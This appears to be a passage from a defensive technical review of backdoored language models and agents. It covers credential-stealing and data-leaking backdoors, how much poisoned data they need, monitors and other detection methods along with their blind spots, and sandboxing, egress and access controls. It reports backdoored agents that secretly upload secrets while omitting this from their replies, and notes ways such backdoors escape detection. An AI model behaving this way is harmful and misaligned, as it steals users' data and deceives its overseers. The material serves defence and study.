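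Yang and colleagues tested other people's defences against their own attack, so they had a reason to want the defences to fail, which is the opposite of the usual bias. Their models also contained some clues to the attack. The poisoned ResNet50 scored about 72% on its original task, compared with 76% for the clean version, and a buyer could check its score against the published figure. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the poisoned model scored 91% and the clean one only 52%. The gap arose because the attackers had already trained the poisoned model on similar images, but a buyer might well see the higher score as a reason to choose it.

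The attacker also needs a fair idea of what the user will do with the model. Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with pictures of faces, then adapted the model to CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the model classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly. Random guessing would get about 10%, so any user would notice the problem.

Help Net Security points out that a clean scan of such a model applies only until the user adapts it. A buyer would therefore have to test the adapted model as well, with the learned pattern in place. That pattern is one of the two conditions for the backdoor, but the buyer would still have to find the trigger.

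## Experiments with backdoored agents that can use tools

Nearly all the backdoors described so far changed what a model wrote or how it classified an image. In an agent, software carries out the model's tool calls, so the payload can be a command that runs within moments of the trigger. Some effects, such as the leak of a password, are irreversible. The user may also not see the command. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how people who run agents review each tool call at first, but switch to automatic approval as they get used to correct results, and then read only the agent's summary.

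Tools also give the defender an advantage, because the software can inspect each call before carrying it out, even if nobody knows the trigger.

### An agent that leaves the upload out of its reply

The most detailed experiment of this kind is *SilentCall* (September 2026), whose models upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Pallakonda and colleagues started from two versions of Qwen3, with four and eight billion weights, and made three poisoned models from each. One was only fine-tuned, while the other two were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for uploading the credentials only when the trigger was present. This extra stage changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so ordinary fine-tuning was enough.

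The main training set contained 3,181 pairs of conversations in which only the year indicated whether the model should issue the upload. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 new requests, once with 2026 and once with an earlier year. A control model trained only on the clean half of each pair never issued the upload, which rules out the base model and the fine-tuning method as the cause of the poisoned models' success rates of over 99%.

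Fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the replies in their training data, with no explicit reward for keeping quiet about the upload. None of them mentioned the upload in the main test, which used greedy decoding (always picking the most likely next token). With more random settings, they mentioned it in less than 0.4% of replies on average. The researchers searched the replies for text that identified the upload, so they could have missed vaguer references.

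In 95% to 97% of triggered cases, the model issued the upload together with the tool call the user wanted. The user would therefore see the task completed and read an account of it that was accurate except for omitting the upload.

An attack counted as successful if the model issued the upload command, even though the storage address in the command did not exist. A real upload would have needed a valid address and a network that allowed the transfer.

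### Other agents that steal data

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, demonstrates a similar attack with a real coding agent. The security firm ran its backdoored model, which Help Net Security identifies as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model sent out the project's credentials. The agent and the model came from different companies, so using a reputable agent does not make an untrusted model safe.

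The title refers to models altered to stop refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery considers the lack of refusals the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them. In a similar demonstration, Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, a trigger phrase makes a fine-tuned Qwen model use a tool to read a file of secrets. Demonstrations like these prove that an attack is possible, but measuring its success rate takes many trials.

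In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested backdoors in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each trigger was a combination of one to five ordinary words from livestreaming, dementia care or the teaching of AI. When triggered, the agent read personal information it had stored about the user and sent it out in a request that looked like a web search. The attack succeeded 94.3% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the model, subject and trigger length. The models lost less than 1% of their score on MT-Bench. All the personal data were synthetic, and the tool calls ran in a controlled sandbox.

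The payload appeared on 0.8% to 1.2% of general prompts when the trigger was a single word, and on at most 0.3% when it was longer. These rates don't show how often the attack would affect livestreamers, its intended victims, because they routinely use livestreaming terms. A buyer is also more likely to activate such a trigger by accident than one based on a future date. A buyer who tried the model on real work and recorded its tool calls might catch the backdoor.

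The safeguards that Zhang and Pei tested did not prevent the theft, because they screened the text coming into the agent and not the requests going out. Zhang and Pei also considered an attacker who uses replies from a fake search service to draw out more information over several turns. They estimated from single-turn success rates that five turns would expose about eight of ten personal details if the user always cooperated, but fewer than one if each turn had only a 25% chance of keeping the exchange going. They did not observe any real users.

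### How much poisoned data the attack needs

Pallakonda and colleagues also trained the four-billion-weight model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned conversations, N, from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones, B, from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%.

Training on fewer than 750 poisoned conversations never installed a backdoor, even when these made up almost half of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations. Near this threshold, four runs with the same amounts of data but different random seeds had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, were almost identical, so a developer who unknowingly trained on the poisoned data could not have told from the loss whether the backdoor had been installed.

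The clean conversations taught the model when not to issue the upload. When N was no larger than B, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors stayed hidden, issuing the upload on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When N was larger than B, only 7 of 27 stayed hidden. With only 795 clean conversations, the typical installed backdoor issued the upload on 94% of ordinary requests, so anyone who looked at the tool calls would have noticed it.

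Other experiments needed much less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' figure of about 250 documents applies to models trained from scratch. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that the same number of documents could backdoor their smallest and largest models, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much training data. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten examples to make an open-weight model write insecure code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Her demonstration cost less than $100 and took about an hour, and she found larger models easier to compromise. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes a coding model that learned from fewer than 100 examples to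 put a malicious script into the web pages it wrote.

| Experiment | Stage of training | Payload | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Training from scratch | Disrupted output | About 250 documents were enough |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Upload of credentials | Fewer than 750 conversations never worked |
| Zhang and Pei | Fine-tuning | Theft of stored personal data | 2,500 examples per trigger; no minimum measured |
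| Paxton-Fear | Fine-tuning | Insecure code | Ten examples were enough |
| *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* | Fine-tuning | Malicious script in web pages | Fewer than 100 examples were enough |

These numbers measure different things, because a document in a pretraining dataset is a different unit from a conversation with several turns and tool calls. The tasks also differ in difficulty. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, describes the study's backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The models in *SilentCall* had to do the user's task, also produce an exact command in the right format, and leave the command out in any other year. Every clean conversation in their training data was an example of when not to produce it.

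Writing insecure code is probably easier to learn, because a coding model already writes code and only has to write it differently. Digital Trends mentions no trigger in Paxton-Fear's demonstration and gives no success rate. If her model wrote insecure code all the time, it had no trigger condition to learn, and its behaviour was not a backdoor in the sense used here. None of these experiments varied the stage of training, the payload and the trigger one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the gap between ten examples and 750.

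The threshold matters most when an outsider poisons data that someone else will use for training. A malicious publisher controls the whole dataset and can easily include thousands of poisoned conversations. The publisher can also test each trained model and discard any in which the backdoor failed, which an outsider can't do. Even against an outsider, 750 is not a safe limit, because it comes from one model size, one payload and one training method.

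### Checking tool calls before they run

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect their backdoor. The one that requires the least access is a monitor that checks tool calls in two stages. First, a small classifier with 66 million weights labels each call, in isolation, as safe, warning or critical. In the recommended version, only critical calls go on to the second stage, where a larger language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call.

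The test covered 10,007 tool calls, of which 3,181 were malicious uploads and 6,826 were legitimate. Both rates in the table refer to calls, not models.

| Version of the monitor | Detection rate | False positive rate | Calls sent to the judge | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | None | 4 ms |
| Critical calls go to Qwen3.5-2B (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
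| Warning and critical calls go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| Critical calls go to gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Critical calls go to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

The classifier had already marked every upload as critical, so the judge could only help by clearing false alarms. Also sending it the calls marked as warnings gave it more legitimate calls to misjudge. The smallest judge made detection slightly worse by approving two uploads in conversations about a related subject. Using the best judge, OpenAI's online model gpt-5-nano, nearly quadruples the delay and sends the agent's conversations to another company, which may defeat the purpose of running a model in-house.

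The 42.9% escalation rate exaggerates the judge's workload in ordinary use, because almost a third of the calls in the test were malicious. The judge received all 3,181 uploads and 1,116 legitimate calls, and the latter were only about 16% of the legitimate total. If each check still took about 1.2 seconds, the average delay on legitimate calls would be

4 ms + 0.1635 × 1,200 ms ≈ 200 ms.

False alarms would be a bigger problem. A false positive rate of 1.73% means about 17 wrongly flagged calls for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and an agent may make dozens of calls during one task. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 50 legitimate calls would be

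1 − (1 − 0.0173)^50 ≈ 58%.

A monitor that blocked every flagged call would interrupt more than half of such tasks. If users had to approve each flagged call instead, they might soon start approving every one without reading it, as people do with agents that have no monitor. Every alarm is false until the trigger appears, which would encourage this habit.

The classifier marked harmless diagnostic commands as critical. It also flagged changes to permissions and scheduled jobs, which is more understandable because these can look like an attack to anyone who hasn't read the user's request. The judge is meant to resolve such cases, but its accuracy depends on its settings. When the researchers ran a judge with a common default level of randomness instead of greedy decoding, detection fell to 73% and the false positive rate rose to 29%. The judge's explanations were not always reliable either.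 In one case it correctly blocked a call but justified this with an address that was not in the call.

The 100% detection rate is much weaker evidence than 3,181 detections would normally be, because every malicious call carried the same payload. The classifier sees only the call, so the test effectively gave it one malicious example. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and give no confidence interval for detection. The repeated calls do test the judge, which read each one in a different conversation.

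The payload was also easy to recognise. The classifier had never seen this command, but the rubric for its training labels listed credential theft and attacker-controlled addresses as signs of a critical call. On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, every upload scored 0.9969, but one legitimate call scored 0.9975. Even with such an obvious payload, no cut-off would have perfectly separated the uploads from the legitimate calls.

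The theft in Zhang and Pei's experiment would be a harder test, because a research agent has good reason to send search requests. They recommend checking outgoing requests for long unreadable strings and for data from the agent's memory. They also recommend requiring explicit permission before an agent can both read private memory and contact arbitrary addresses. They have not tested either measure.

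A monitor of this kind is least useful when the payload is in the agent's work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoored model that writes the attacker's payload into code when it recognises a certain software project. The tool call would only save a file that the user had asked for, so the monitor would have no reason to block it unless it found the flaw in the code.

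### Sampling the model at high temperature

A buyer who has the weights can also look for the payload before using the model, by making its output more random. Temperature, T, is the setting that controls this randomness. If the model gives token i a score z_i, it picks that token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A higher temperature brings token probabilities closer together. If one token is 1,000 times less likely than another at T = 1, it is only about 32 times less likely at T = 2. Pallakonda and colleagues reasoned that the upload should therefore appear occasionally even when the year is wrong.

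With greedy decoding, the poisoned models issued the upload on at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. At a temperature of 2, the rate rose to between 2.1% and 4.1%, depending on the model. The clean fine-tuned models never issued it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. The researchers' rule flags a model if the upload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials. It correctly classified all six poisoned models and both clean ones.

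They recognised the upload by its exact text, which a buyer would not know. They suggest using the monitor's classifier instead but did not test this. The classifier wrongly marks about 16% of legitimate calls as critical, so its false alarms could far outnumber the uploads if the payload appears in only 2% to 4% of trials. A buyer might do better to look for repetition. At those rates, 3,000 trials would produce roughly 60 to 120 copies of the same upload in unrelated conversations, and a command that kept sending data to one address would stand out. An attacker could make this harder by varying the command.

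The extra reinforcement learning had little effect on the attack success rate, but it helped hide the backdoor from this test. In the smaller model, it reduced the rate at T = 2 from 3.0% to 2.1% in the better of the two versions. That was still well above the threshold, but the training had not specifically targeted high temperatures.

### Comparing the weights with those of a clean model

The third method uses the clean reference model mentioned earlier, which a hub would train with the suspect's recipe. For each block of weights they examined, Pallakonda and colleagues calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

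D = max over w of |F_suspect(w) − F_base(w)|,

where F(w) is the share of weights in the block that are no larger than w. D is 0 if fine-tuning has left the distribution of weights unchanged, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. Each model's score is its largest D, and the test compares the suspect's score with the clean model's.

In the four-billion-parameter models, the poisoned version scored 0.0067 and the clean one 0.0030, a ratio of 2.2. In the eight-billion-parameter models, the poisoned version scored 0.0410 and the clean one 0.0280, a ratio of about 1.5. The larger clean model scored about nine times higher than the smaller clean one, so a single cut-off for all models would not work.

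Part of the difference came from longer training, because the poisoned models had twice as much data and so took about twice as many steps. When the researchers compared models after the same number of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, and the second is below their proposed cut-off of 1.3. They also compared activations on 500 prompts without the trigger, which separated poisoned from clean models at the larger size but barely did so at the smaller one. They set the cut-offs using only one clean model of each size, so they could not measure how much clean models differ by chance.

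The clean reference models were trained on the same conversations as the poisoned ones, minus the poisoned halves. A hub would seldom have a publisher's training data, and a dishonest publisher could misdescribe the training. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how closely the reference must match the model being checked. Their result shows that poisoning detectably changed these models' weights, but a hub checking an unknown publisher's model could easily mistake the effects of different training data for signs of poisoning.

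### Looking for side effects in safety benchmarks

The fourth method failed. Pallakonda and colleagues checked whether poisoning had lowered the models' scores on four benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias and unnecessary refusals. Hughes and colleagues had suggested one of these, TruthfulQA, as a possible source of warning signs. The original eight-billion-weight model scored 67.0 on it, the poisoned version 55.6 and the clean fine-tuned version 55.3, so a buyer could not take the drop as evidence of tampering. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones.

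The only large gap between the poisoned and clean models was on BBQ, a test of social bias. The poisoned eight-billion-parameter model scored 84.6 and the clean one 92.3, but the smaller models showed no comparable gap. The researchers had only one clean model of each size, so they could not tell whether the gap came from the poisoned data or chance.

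## How isolated environments limit a backdoored model

A model's weights cannot open a network connection or delete a file, so a backdoor does harm only when software or a person acts on the model's output. Even a chat window can act on a reply. Matsuoka lists interfaces that automatically load web addresses in the output as one way data can leak.

He writes the conditions for a successful theft as

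S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R,

where ∧ means "and". The model needs access to a secret (S), the trigger has to occur (T), the model needs authority to act (A), the system has to allow a route out (E), and someone has to be able to receive the data (R). Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Isolation limits S, A and E. Other payloads have fewer conditions. Deleting files requires no route out and no recipient, and insecure code requires only a trigger and someone who uses the code.

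### The inference server and the agent's commands

A company can separately isolate at least two parts of an agent. The inference server loads the weights and turns prompts into replies. The tool environment runs the agent's commands and may be on a different machine.

A sandbox around the inference server limits the damage from malicious code in a model file, but not from the agent's commands if they run elsewhere with the user's permissions. The company with the poisoned coding agent could have kept the model on a locked-down server and still lost its credentials, because the agent would have uploaded them from a developer's machine. For defending against a backdoor in the weights, isolating the tool environment is therefore more important than isolating the inference server.

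The sandbox also has to cover every program the agent can start. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that many products sandbox only the agent's shell commands and leave extensions and start-up scripts outside. It also explains that checking commands can't replace a sandbox, because an application can inspect a command before running it but can't monitor what the resulting program does. The tool-call monitor in *SilentCall* has the same limitation. Operating-system rules, by contrast, apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

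Filtering the code that a model writes has similar weaknesses. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a library that turned questions about data into Python code and removed dangerous operations before running it. NVIDIA's security testers got past the filter, and some of their methods still worked after the first fixes. The library's maintainers later offered a sandbox as well. The testers used prompt injection, but the same weakness would apply to code from a backdoored model.

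### Loading the model file

A data-only file format removes the risk that loading the weights will run an attacker's code. The most common such format is safetensors, which Hugging Face designed to replace Pickle. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file with a short header in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by the raw numbers. The file contains no executable code, and a 100 MB limit on the header stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory. Loading is also fast. The user still has to trust the library that reads the file.

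Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the safetensors library. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the results allowed all three to move towards making it their default. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could itself run malicious code, so anyone with older models is safer converting untrusted files inside a sandbox. LWN, a technology news site, expects Pickle models to remain in use for a long time.

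Safetensors can store backdoored weights just as it stores clean ones. It also covers only the weights, while a downloaded model usually includes other files. Matsuoka points to chat templates, which software uses to assemble each prompt. Altering a template can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

### Separating programs from the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and network connections, and programs use it through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel an untrusted program can reach.

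The lightest sandboxes are rules the kernel applies to a process, such as a list of files the process may open or system calls it may make. Linux provides Landlock and seccomp for this, and macOS provides Seatbelt. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that most sandboxes for agents, including those built into Claude Code and Codex, rely on operating-system features or a programming language's runtime and do not give the agent a separate kernel.

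A container gives a program its own view of the file system, processes and network, but the program still calls the host's kernel directly. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain that blocking more system calls makes a container safer but breaks programs that need them. They report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A coding agent that installs packages and builds software is likely to need many of these calls.

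gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel called the Sentry between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and handles system calls itself. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that no call passes straight through to the host and that the Sentry may make only a limited set of host calls. An attacker would therefore usually have to compromise the Sentry and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that it can reach. gVisor still relies on the host for protection against hardware attacks and programs that use up memory or processing time.

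A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to run its customers' code, creates microVMs using KVM, the virtualisation feature of the Linux kernel. Programs inside a microVM can use all the features of its kernel, because Firecracker treats that kernel as untrusted too. The defender has to trust the processor, KVM and Firecracker. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, an older program that does the same job. A second sandbox, the jailer, restricts Firecracker in case someone takes control of it.

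Firecracker's small size also limits its uses. In an early post, AWS wrote that Firecracker did not support any accelerators. That would have ruled it out for an inference server that needs a graphics processor, but commands such as editing files and running tests seldom need one.

An offline machine has no network connection, so its isolation does not depend on software enforcing network rules, but the defender has to trust the people who carry files in and out.

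### What isolation costs

The table's measurements come from different machines, so only large differences mean much. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about a competing system called Edera, gives the start-up times for Docker, gVisor and Kata, which runs containers inside virtual machines. It also gives the higher figure for Firecracker. Agache and colleagues give the lower figure, for their own system with a minimal kernel. The gVisor overheads come from a healthcare agent deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), and Kata's memory use comes from *Quark* (2023), which presents a rival to Kata. The entry for process limits is a design goal of *Sandlock* (2026), a tool that confines code written by agents.

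| Layer | What the defender must trust | Start-up time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The host's kernel and the rules | Under 0.01 s (goal) | Close to normal speed (goal) |
| Docker container | The host's kernel and the container's settings | 0.57 s | Close to normal speed |
| gVisor | The Sentry and the parts of the host's kernel it uses | 0.68 s | 2–5 ms per new connection; 20–40% on sequential file reads |
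| Firecracker microVM | Firecracker, KVM and the processor | From under 0.125 s to 2.4 s | Under 5 MB of memory per microVM |
| Kata container | The virtual machine software, the host's kernel and the processor | 1.9 s | 184 MB of memory |
| Offline machine | The people and storage devices that move files | None added | No downloads or online services |

The two Firecracker figures differ by a factor of about 19, so the set-up matters a great deal. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) reports the opposite order to the table, with gVisor taking about 656 ms to start and answer a request, longer than a Linux microVM. Operators can hide the delay by starting microVMs in advance, as AWS does.

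For most agents, these delays are small compared with the time the model takes to respond. In the healthcare deployment, each reply took between 500 and 3,000 ms, so a few milliseconds per connection made no practical difference. A coding agent that compiles a large project might slow down more, because it makes many system calls. Edera, which competes with gVisor, cites a 2019 study in which system calls were 2 to 11 times slower under gVisor, but gVisor has since replaced its default mechanism. The slowdown is therefore a weak reason to run an untrusted agent without isolation.

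### How strong the boundaries are

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one machine, of which three were based on microVMs, one on gVisor and one on containers. They ran the same small programs in each and counted the different kinds of system call that reached the host. There were 5 to 25 kinds with the microVM products, 33 to 41 with gVisor and 57 to 62 with the container product. They also ran 28 checks for leaked information about the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers. Two of the microVM products leaked nothing and the third leaked one item, while gVisor leaked two and the container product leaked ten.

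These results support the usual ranking of microVMs above gVisor and gVisor above containers, but a third test gave a different order. Andronchik and Lokhmakov listed 14 system features linked to known types of attack and counted how many a sandboxed program could reach. The count was 5 in gVisor, 11 in the container product, and 7, 11 and 12 in the three microVM products. The microVM counts may overstate the risk, because some of these features belong to the microVM's own kernel, and an attacker who compromised that kernel would still be inside the virtual machine.

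An older comparison is also less favourable to virtual machines. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) measured how much of the host's kernel each platform used and found Kata no better than ordinary containers. But the amount of kernel code that normal programs use is only a rough guide to what an attacker could exploit. Neither comparison tested whether a capable attacker could escape.

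A sandbox can fail through a flaw in the kernel or the virtualisation software. A container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that ordinary programs can exploit is also a danger inside the container until the host installs the fix. Fixes can arrive late. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of the underlying engines usually had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, but the products built on those engines took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt new versions. One engine had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour, because nobody had published a study of its security and its developers did not routinely test it with malformed inputs.

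Configuration errors can remove a sandbox's protection even when its code has no flaws. The container product ran in privileged mode by default, which switched off Docker's standard filter on system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked seven protective layers, and users could restore five of them only by changing the product's source code. One of the microVM products gave programs inside it access to a powerful virtualisation feature. A company that chose either product for its type of sandbox would have had less protection than it expected.

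Many users have no sandbox. Matsuoka notes that OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, leaves its sandbox off by default. In Prasakis's survey of 68 people who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own contacts and university forums and treats the result as anecdotal. Respondents named practical obstacles, such as having to set up their tools again inside the sandbox.

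### Controlling where data can go

A sandbox can protect the host completely and still let an agent send out every file in the sandbox. Prasakis therefore distinguishes the sandbox's boundary with the host from its boundary with the network. gVisor, for example, lets programs make network connections as an ordinary container does, unless the operator adds separate rules.

Egress control starts from default deny, which blocks every connection that no rule permits. The operator then writes an allow-list of approved destinations and can enforce it by sending all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf.

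*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source tool that runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card, so the agent has to request every connection through a proxy. If the destination is on the allow-list, the proxy looks up its IP address and refuses internal addresses, including those where cloud machines get their credentials. A separate program checks the request against a policy and signs a record of the decision. The proxy then connects to the address it checked, so nobody can substitute another one after the check. For an encrypted connection, it also confirms that the server name in the opening message matches the approved name. A request for an unlisted destination waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

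Name lookups need to be controlled separately from connections. Before connecting to a site, a computer asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's address, and that request can reach a server run by the domain's owner. The requested name can therefore carry data out even if the computer never connects to the site. One AI developer's network filter failed to cover this route in 2026. In Ghosh's system, the microVM can't make lookups, and the proxy looks up an unlisted name only after a person has approved it. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to trusted servers, but this closes the route only if those servers also refuse to look up unapproved names.

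The system passed all 13 end-to-end checks. Tests with malformed inputs exposed nine faults, which Ghosh fixed. This is evidence that the rules work as designed in the cases he tried, though he built the tool and designed the tests himself. The tool's first version also runs Firecracker without the jailer.

### Why an approved destination can still leak data

An allow-list determines which sites an agent can contact but not what it sends them. Code-hosting sites and cloud storage services accept uploads from many customers, so a rule that approves the whole site also allows uploads to an attacker's account. If the payload in *SilentCall* had sent the credentials to a storage service the company also used, an allow-list of domain names would have let the upload through.

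Some sites also pass data on to other sites. Ghosh gives the example of a service that downloads software packages written in Go. It fetches material from other sites at the caller's request, so the request itself can relay information to them. His tool offers this service as an optional allow-list entry, with a warning.

Encryption makes such leaks harder to spot, because on most encrypted connections the proxy can read the destination but not the content. An operator can let the proxy decrypt the traffic and search it for known secrets. This works better for passwords, which are fixed strings, than for confidential source code, which may look much like the code the agent is supposed to send. Decryption also makes the proxy a more attractive target, because an attacker who controls it can read the decrypted traffic.

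Narrower rules help, and *Sandlock* argues for specifying the type of request and the path within a site, so that an agent could download a package but not upload a file. A company could also copy the packages it needs to an internal server and remove the public site from the list. Neither measure fully protects a site that the agent must send free text to, such as the search service in Zhang and Pei's experiment.

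Confidential computing uses processor features to encrypt a program's memory so that whoever runs the host machine can't read it. This can protect a company's prompts and files from a cloud provider, but it doesn't restrict the model, which still receives the data in readable form and can send them through any connection the agent has.

### One agent in four deployments

The table is based on analysis, not an experiment. It assumes that the same backdoored coding agent meets its trigger in each of four deployments and that the sandbox itself does not fail. On the laptop, the agent has all the user's permissions. In the container, it can change the user's real project folder. The microVM and the offline machine each hold a copy of the folder, and the offline machine also runs the model locally. The table leaves out damage the agent could do with credentials for other systems, since this depends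 on what those credentials permit.

| Deployment | Uploading files | Deleting files | Writing insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop without a sandbox | Succeeds for any file the user can read | Succeeds for any file the user can delete | Succeeds if people use the code |
| Container with open internet access | Succeeds for the project folder; other files are out of reach | Succeeds for the project folder | Succeeds if people use the code |
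| MicroVM with an allow-list | Fails for unapproved sites; may succeed through an approved one | Affects only the copy, unless the user accepts the deletions | Succeeds if people use the code |
| Offline machine | Fails, unless someone carries the data out | Affects everything the agent can change on that machine | Succeeds if people use the code |

The container protects the user's private documents and saved passwords if they are outside the project folder, but it does not protect the project itself, which may be the most valuable thing on the laptop. A microVM with access to the same folder and the open internet would not protect the project either. The improvement in the third row comes from the allow-list and working on a copy.

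Ghosh's system limits the damage from deletion by putting the project on a read-only disk and storing the agent's changes separately. When the job ends, the user receives a list of changes and can decline to apply them. Matsuoka similarly concludes that an isolated agent with a recoverable snapshot can destroy its temporary workspace, but the operator can restore it. An offline machine with the only copy of a project would be worse protected against deletion than a microVM with a spare copy, though better protected against theft.

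### Harm carried by the output

The last column is the same in every row because any planted weakness leaves the sandbox with the code and ends up on the company's servers or customers' machines.

The same path can make the other two payloads possible again. A backdoored agent that cannot upload anything could write code that does so into the program it is working on, which might later run with internet access and real data. Keeping the agent offline only delays such a payload until someone releases the software.

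Some files can run before anyone decides to use the agent's work, because software projects contain settings that start programs automatically, for example when a developer opens the project or submits a change. NVIDIA recommends that agents never be able to modify their own configuration files, even with the user's approval. Ghosh's tool requires explicit consent before copying changes to many such files out of the sandbox. These rules remove an automatic way for the agent's files to run, but they don't show whether an ordinary source file is safe.

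NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance excludes manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility. Ghosh cautions that a complete record of an agent's actions does not prove that its work was harmless. A company therefore has to check the code a model writes separately, as it would a contribution from a stranger. Tools such as CodeQL can help, but finding code that breaks the company's own rules, such as who may approve a payment, would probably require a person who knows those rules.

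The company can also run the finished software in a separate sandbox. A typical business application contacts far fewer sites than a coding agent, so its allow-list can be shorter. This could stop a hidden upload to an unapproved site. It would do much less against a flaw that lets an attacker log in through the application's normal web page, because the application has to accept connections there. If the model's output is advice or a summary, there is no program to sandbox, and protection depends on the person who reads it.

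## How access controls limit a backdoored model

Access controls limit what an agent may do in the systems its sandbox lets it reach. Without them, an agent confined to a few approved systems could still do serious damage there. For example, an agent that can reach the company's mail server may be able to email anyone, and one that can reach the company's cloud account may be able to delete its servers.

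### A theft through a permitted tool

*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) demonstrates a backdoored model that breaks no access rule. Kaplan trained an adapter for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 200 synthetic examples. Half were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals, and the other half paired confidential drug data with a theft. The model then acted as a research assistant at a fictional drug company, with tools for sending email, searching and saving notes.

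In Kaplan's published example, a researcher pastes in a compound's code and test results, marked confidential, and asks for help with a section on stability. The model tries to email the data to an outside address stored in the adapter's weights, then answers without mentioning the email. The email tool was a dummy that sent nothing. Kaplan calls the model weak and gives no attack success rate.

Kaplan points out that running the model on the drug company's own computers would not have helped, because the company had given the assistant the email tool. He concludes that the only remaining defence is to watch what the model does, and his own company, Origin, is building software for this. But the drug company could also have changed the assistant's permissions. Kaplan did not test the changes in the table, and the answers there follow from the single email he describes.

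| Change | Would it have stopped the email? | Work it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the email tool | Yes | All email by the assistant |
| Allow only company addresses | Yes | Email to outside partners, suppliers and regulators |
| Let the assistant write drafts but not send them | Yes, unless the researcher sent the draft | Sending email unattended |
| Block outside email once a session contains confidential data | Yes, if the software recognised the data | Sharing confidential results with approved partners |
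| Require approval for each outside email | Only if the researcher read the request and refused | Unattended email to outsiders |
| Limit the assistant to ten emails a day | No | Larger mailings |
| Use an email credential that expires after an hour | No, because it would still have been valid | Tasks that outlast the credential, unless the software renews it |

The researcher wanted help with a document, so the model did not need the email tool in that conversation. The company could have granted it only for tasks that involve correspondence. The search tool would still have been a risk, because an attacker could train the model to put the data into a search query, as Zhang and Pei did. The rule about company addresses would fail if the attacker controlled an employee's mailbox. The confidential data in Kaplan's example was easy to recognise because the researcher had labelled it, but unlabelled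 test results would be harder to spot.

### Identities, credentials and tool permissions

Coding agents often run with all the permissions of the person who started them. If the agent has its own account instead, the company can give it fewer permissions and cancel its access without locking out an employee. The company can also tell from the logs which actions were the agent's.

An agent's credentials should give access only to what the current task requires and expire soon afterwards. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and using a broker, a separate program that issues short-lived tokens on demand. CyberScoop reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies (CISA, 2026) also calls for short-lived credentials, along with a verified identity for each agent. An expiry time limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but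 it does little to stop a backdoored model from misusing a valid token during the task.

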